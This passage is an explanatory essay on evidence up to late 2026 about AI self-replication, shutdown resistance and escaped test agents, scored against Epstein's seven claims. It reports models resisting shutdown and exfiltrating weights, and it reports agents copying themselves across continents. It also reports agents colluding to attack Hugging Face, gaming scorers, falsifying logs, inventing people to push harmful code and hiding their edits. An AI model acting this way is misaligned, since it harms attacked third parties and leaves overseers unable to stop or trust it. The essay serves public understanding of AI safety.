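*RepliBench*, AISI's April 2025 set of tests, consists of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The five models tested could rent computers from cloud companies, write self-spreading programs, and obtain model weights protected by simple security. They had difficulty passing the identity checks that companies make on new customers and setting up copies that would keep running. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts would meet it.

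According to AISI, a model that fails the separate tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. On AISI's measure, quoted by Air and colleagues, models' ability to replicate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

Other researchers have tested the whole process. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave an open-weight model direct access to a second computer, and it copied itself there in 70 per cent of trials. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told the model to first break into a deliberately vulnerable server, then install a working model and the software that lets a model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

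| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models in this table replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' computers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead. Counting refusals as failures also lowers the success rates, from 33 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 19 to 7 per cent for the larger Qwen model. Even so, Claude improved from 6 to 81 per cent in only nine months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have produced stronger models since.

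The models were better at breaking in than at copying themselves. The larger Qwen model took full control of the server in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but it started the copying stage in only 15 of them and finished it in nine. The smaller model transferred its weights in 27 runs and got the copy working in 16. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers that ran out of time and agents that ran out of working memory. Better supporting software could probably reduce both problems.

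In another demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers ended it. Each copy received the original prompt along with the weights, so it had the instructions for making further copies, just as each copy of von Neumann's machine receives the machine's description.

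A population of such copies would grow only if each one made, on average, more than one successor before somebody removed it. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, with a different target each time, the success rate was 9 per cent for the second generation and 6 per cent for the third. A copy that made one attempt an hour, succeeded 6 per cent of the time and survived for ten days would leave about 14 successors, but it would need 240 targets. The researchers gave their models the target's address, left out the usual defences and made sure the machine could run the copy. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

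### Does a model want to protect itself?

Most of the evidence about what models do without being told to comes from experiments on shutdown. In another Palisade study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) warned models that their computer might shut down before they had finished a task. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials, even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. Others did so far less often. The wording and position of the instruction both affected the results. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

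Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives a more ordinary explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they told it that complying with shutdown came first, it no longer resisted.

According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade had given other models a similar instruction, telling them that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". This mostly reduced their resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain Gemini's behaviour but not Grok's.

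Neither result shows that a model values its own existence, which Epstein expected machines to do. Omohundro predicted in 2007 that machines would resist shutdown in order to finish a task, and a machine that resists for that reason has no reason to resist once the task is done. A useful experiment would shut models down when they had nothing left to do, because a machine that valued its own existence would still resist.

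Another experiment, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, fits Omohundro's account less well. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after good interactions with it. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals, but Dawn Song, whose team ran the Berkeley experiments, said her prompts did not do this. A later Fortune article (2026) suggests that models may have learned from human writing to protect others. Training on billions of human sentences could plausibly lead a machine to imitate its makers, as Epstein expected, but nobody has shown that it caused this behavior.

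Attempts by models to copy themselves also depend on the situation. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running. However, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

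### How did people stop the agents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems that their operators had not meant them to access. The best-documented cases all happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work on security puzzles, each supposedly isolated from the others. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They were mainly trying to learn how the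 automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

It took people a long time to stop them, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows.

- In late May, staff saw an agent leaving messages for others and cases of forbidden Internet access, but the warning did not reach the people who later needed it.
- In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. This happened to wipe out the messages. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the Internet.
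- Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July.
- On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led the company to start ending the test runs.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the attack (OpenAI, 2026). The shutdown worked, but people took weeks to understand that it was needed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

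Epstein might have recognised the crowd of identical minds, but OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so the crowd did not come from self-replication. The agents also did not consistently protect themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked or deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the group. This is evidence against a general urge to survive, but ending a run may be a poor equivalent of death because it does not delete the model.

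The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but people need the same records to know when to stop an agent.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it had no Internet access, although a mistake had left the connection open. Claude did not copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape. Anthropic halted its security tests on 23 July, the day the review began, but these runs had already ended. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious, and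 Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment in September.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The public repository removed the package within about an hour, and the session ran out of time while the model was preparing another. An internal research model broke into a company's system and stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and did not stop in any of them after recognising that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

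Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. By September it instead blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal anything.

It also tested whether an instruction would have stopped Mythos 5. Researchers replayed parts of the run with an added reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. An instruction can therefore stop the model, but less reliably than ending the run.

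According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents Internet access, and none tried to break out of the test environment. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had not found this kind of concealment in its four incidents. The activity began on 25 July and was still going on when staff received an alert on 28 July. They ended every run within an hour.

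The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another model that OpenAI paused after it got out of its test environment and posted on a public website. By September, laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

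Whether people lost control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". None of these incidents meets that definition, because the operators could end the runs as soon as they knew about them. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's failed repair in early July comes much closer to meeting this second definition.

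The operators of all these agents wanted to stop them once they found out. By contrast, a criminal who attacks companies with an AI agent wants it to keep going, and can restart it after the victim has blocked it. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider such criminal use a bigger worry than an AI getting out of control by itself. Epstein's sixth claim is also strongest here. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public, and a criminal could use such a model to build a worm that copied itself onto other people's machines. The owners could still switch off their machines, as they could with the Morris worm, but they would first have to find the copies.

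### Did the models mutate?

People make new versions of AI models through deliberate training, much as Farmer and Belin expected people to edit the "genes" of artificial organisms. Copying errors have played no visible part. The copies that Air and colleagues studied had different settings and start-up files, but they ran the same model.

Training can still produce behaviour that nobody designed. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. OpenAI found that during one training run used to develop its research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access and sent one another forbidden messages. It thinks training reinforced the probing and so may have contributed to the attack. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in Tierra, except that it acts on the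 behaviour of one model and does not need a population of copies.

Developers can also select against unwanted behaviour. Anthropic found that biased reasoning was generally less common in its newer models, and that extra training on good conduct reduced it. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

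Agents influenced one another without any change to their weights. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another posted a message giving permission. Ralph Merkle had feared that replicators would exchange instructions and evolve. These agents did exchange instructions, but they kept what they learned in messages and working notes, which people could delete more easily than they could retrain a model.

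### The seven claims

| Epstein's claim | Evidence up to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A true AI will want to replicate and protect itself | Some models resist shutdown, often to finish a task. They try to copy themselves in some experiments, but AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts. | Partly supported, with no general drive shown |
| 2. It will mutate | Models change through training, which sometimes strengthens behaviour that nobody wanted. | True only in a loose sense |
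| 3. Copies will replicate through the Net | A Qwen model copied itself across four computers in three continents, on instruction and against easy targets. | Shown in tests |
| 4. Somebody will adapt a commercial clone and set it loose | Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves. | Right about the copying and altering, but not yet about the escape |
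| 5. It could easily multiply a millionfold, and people would barely notice | Models are large and need scarce, expensive processors. A few copies could look like normal activity. | Wrong about a million, plausible for a few |
| 6. There will be no way to turn the copies off | Operators ended the runs they caught, sometimes after long delays. Nobody can recall published weights. | False of the agents in these incidents, but partly true of published models |
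| 7. All this has to happen | The parts that have happened depended on people's decisions to publish models, train them and connect them to the Internet. | Not established |
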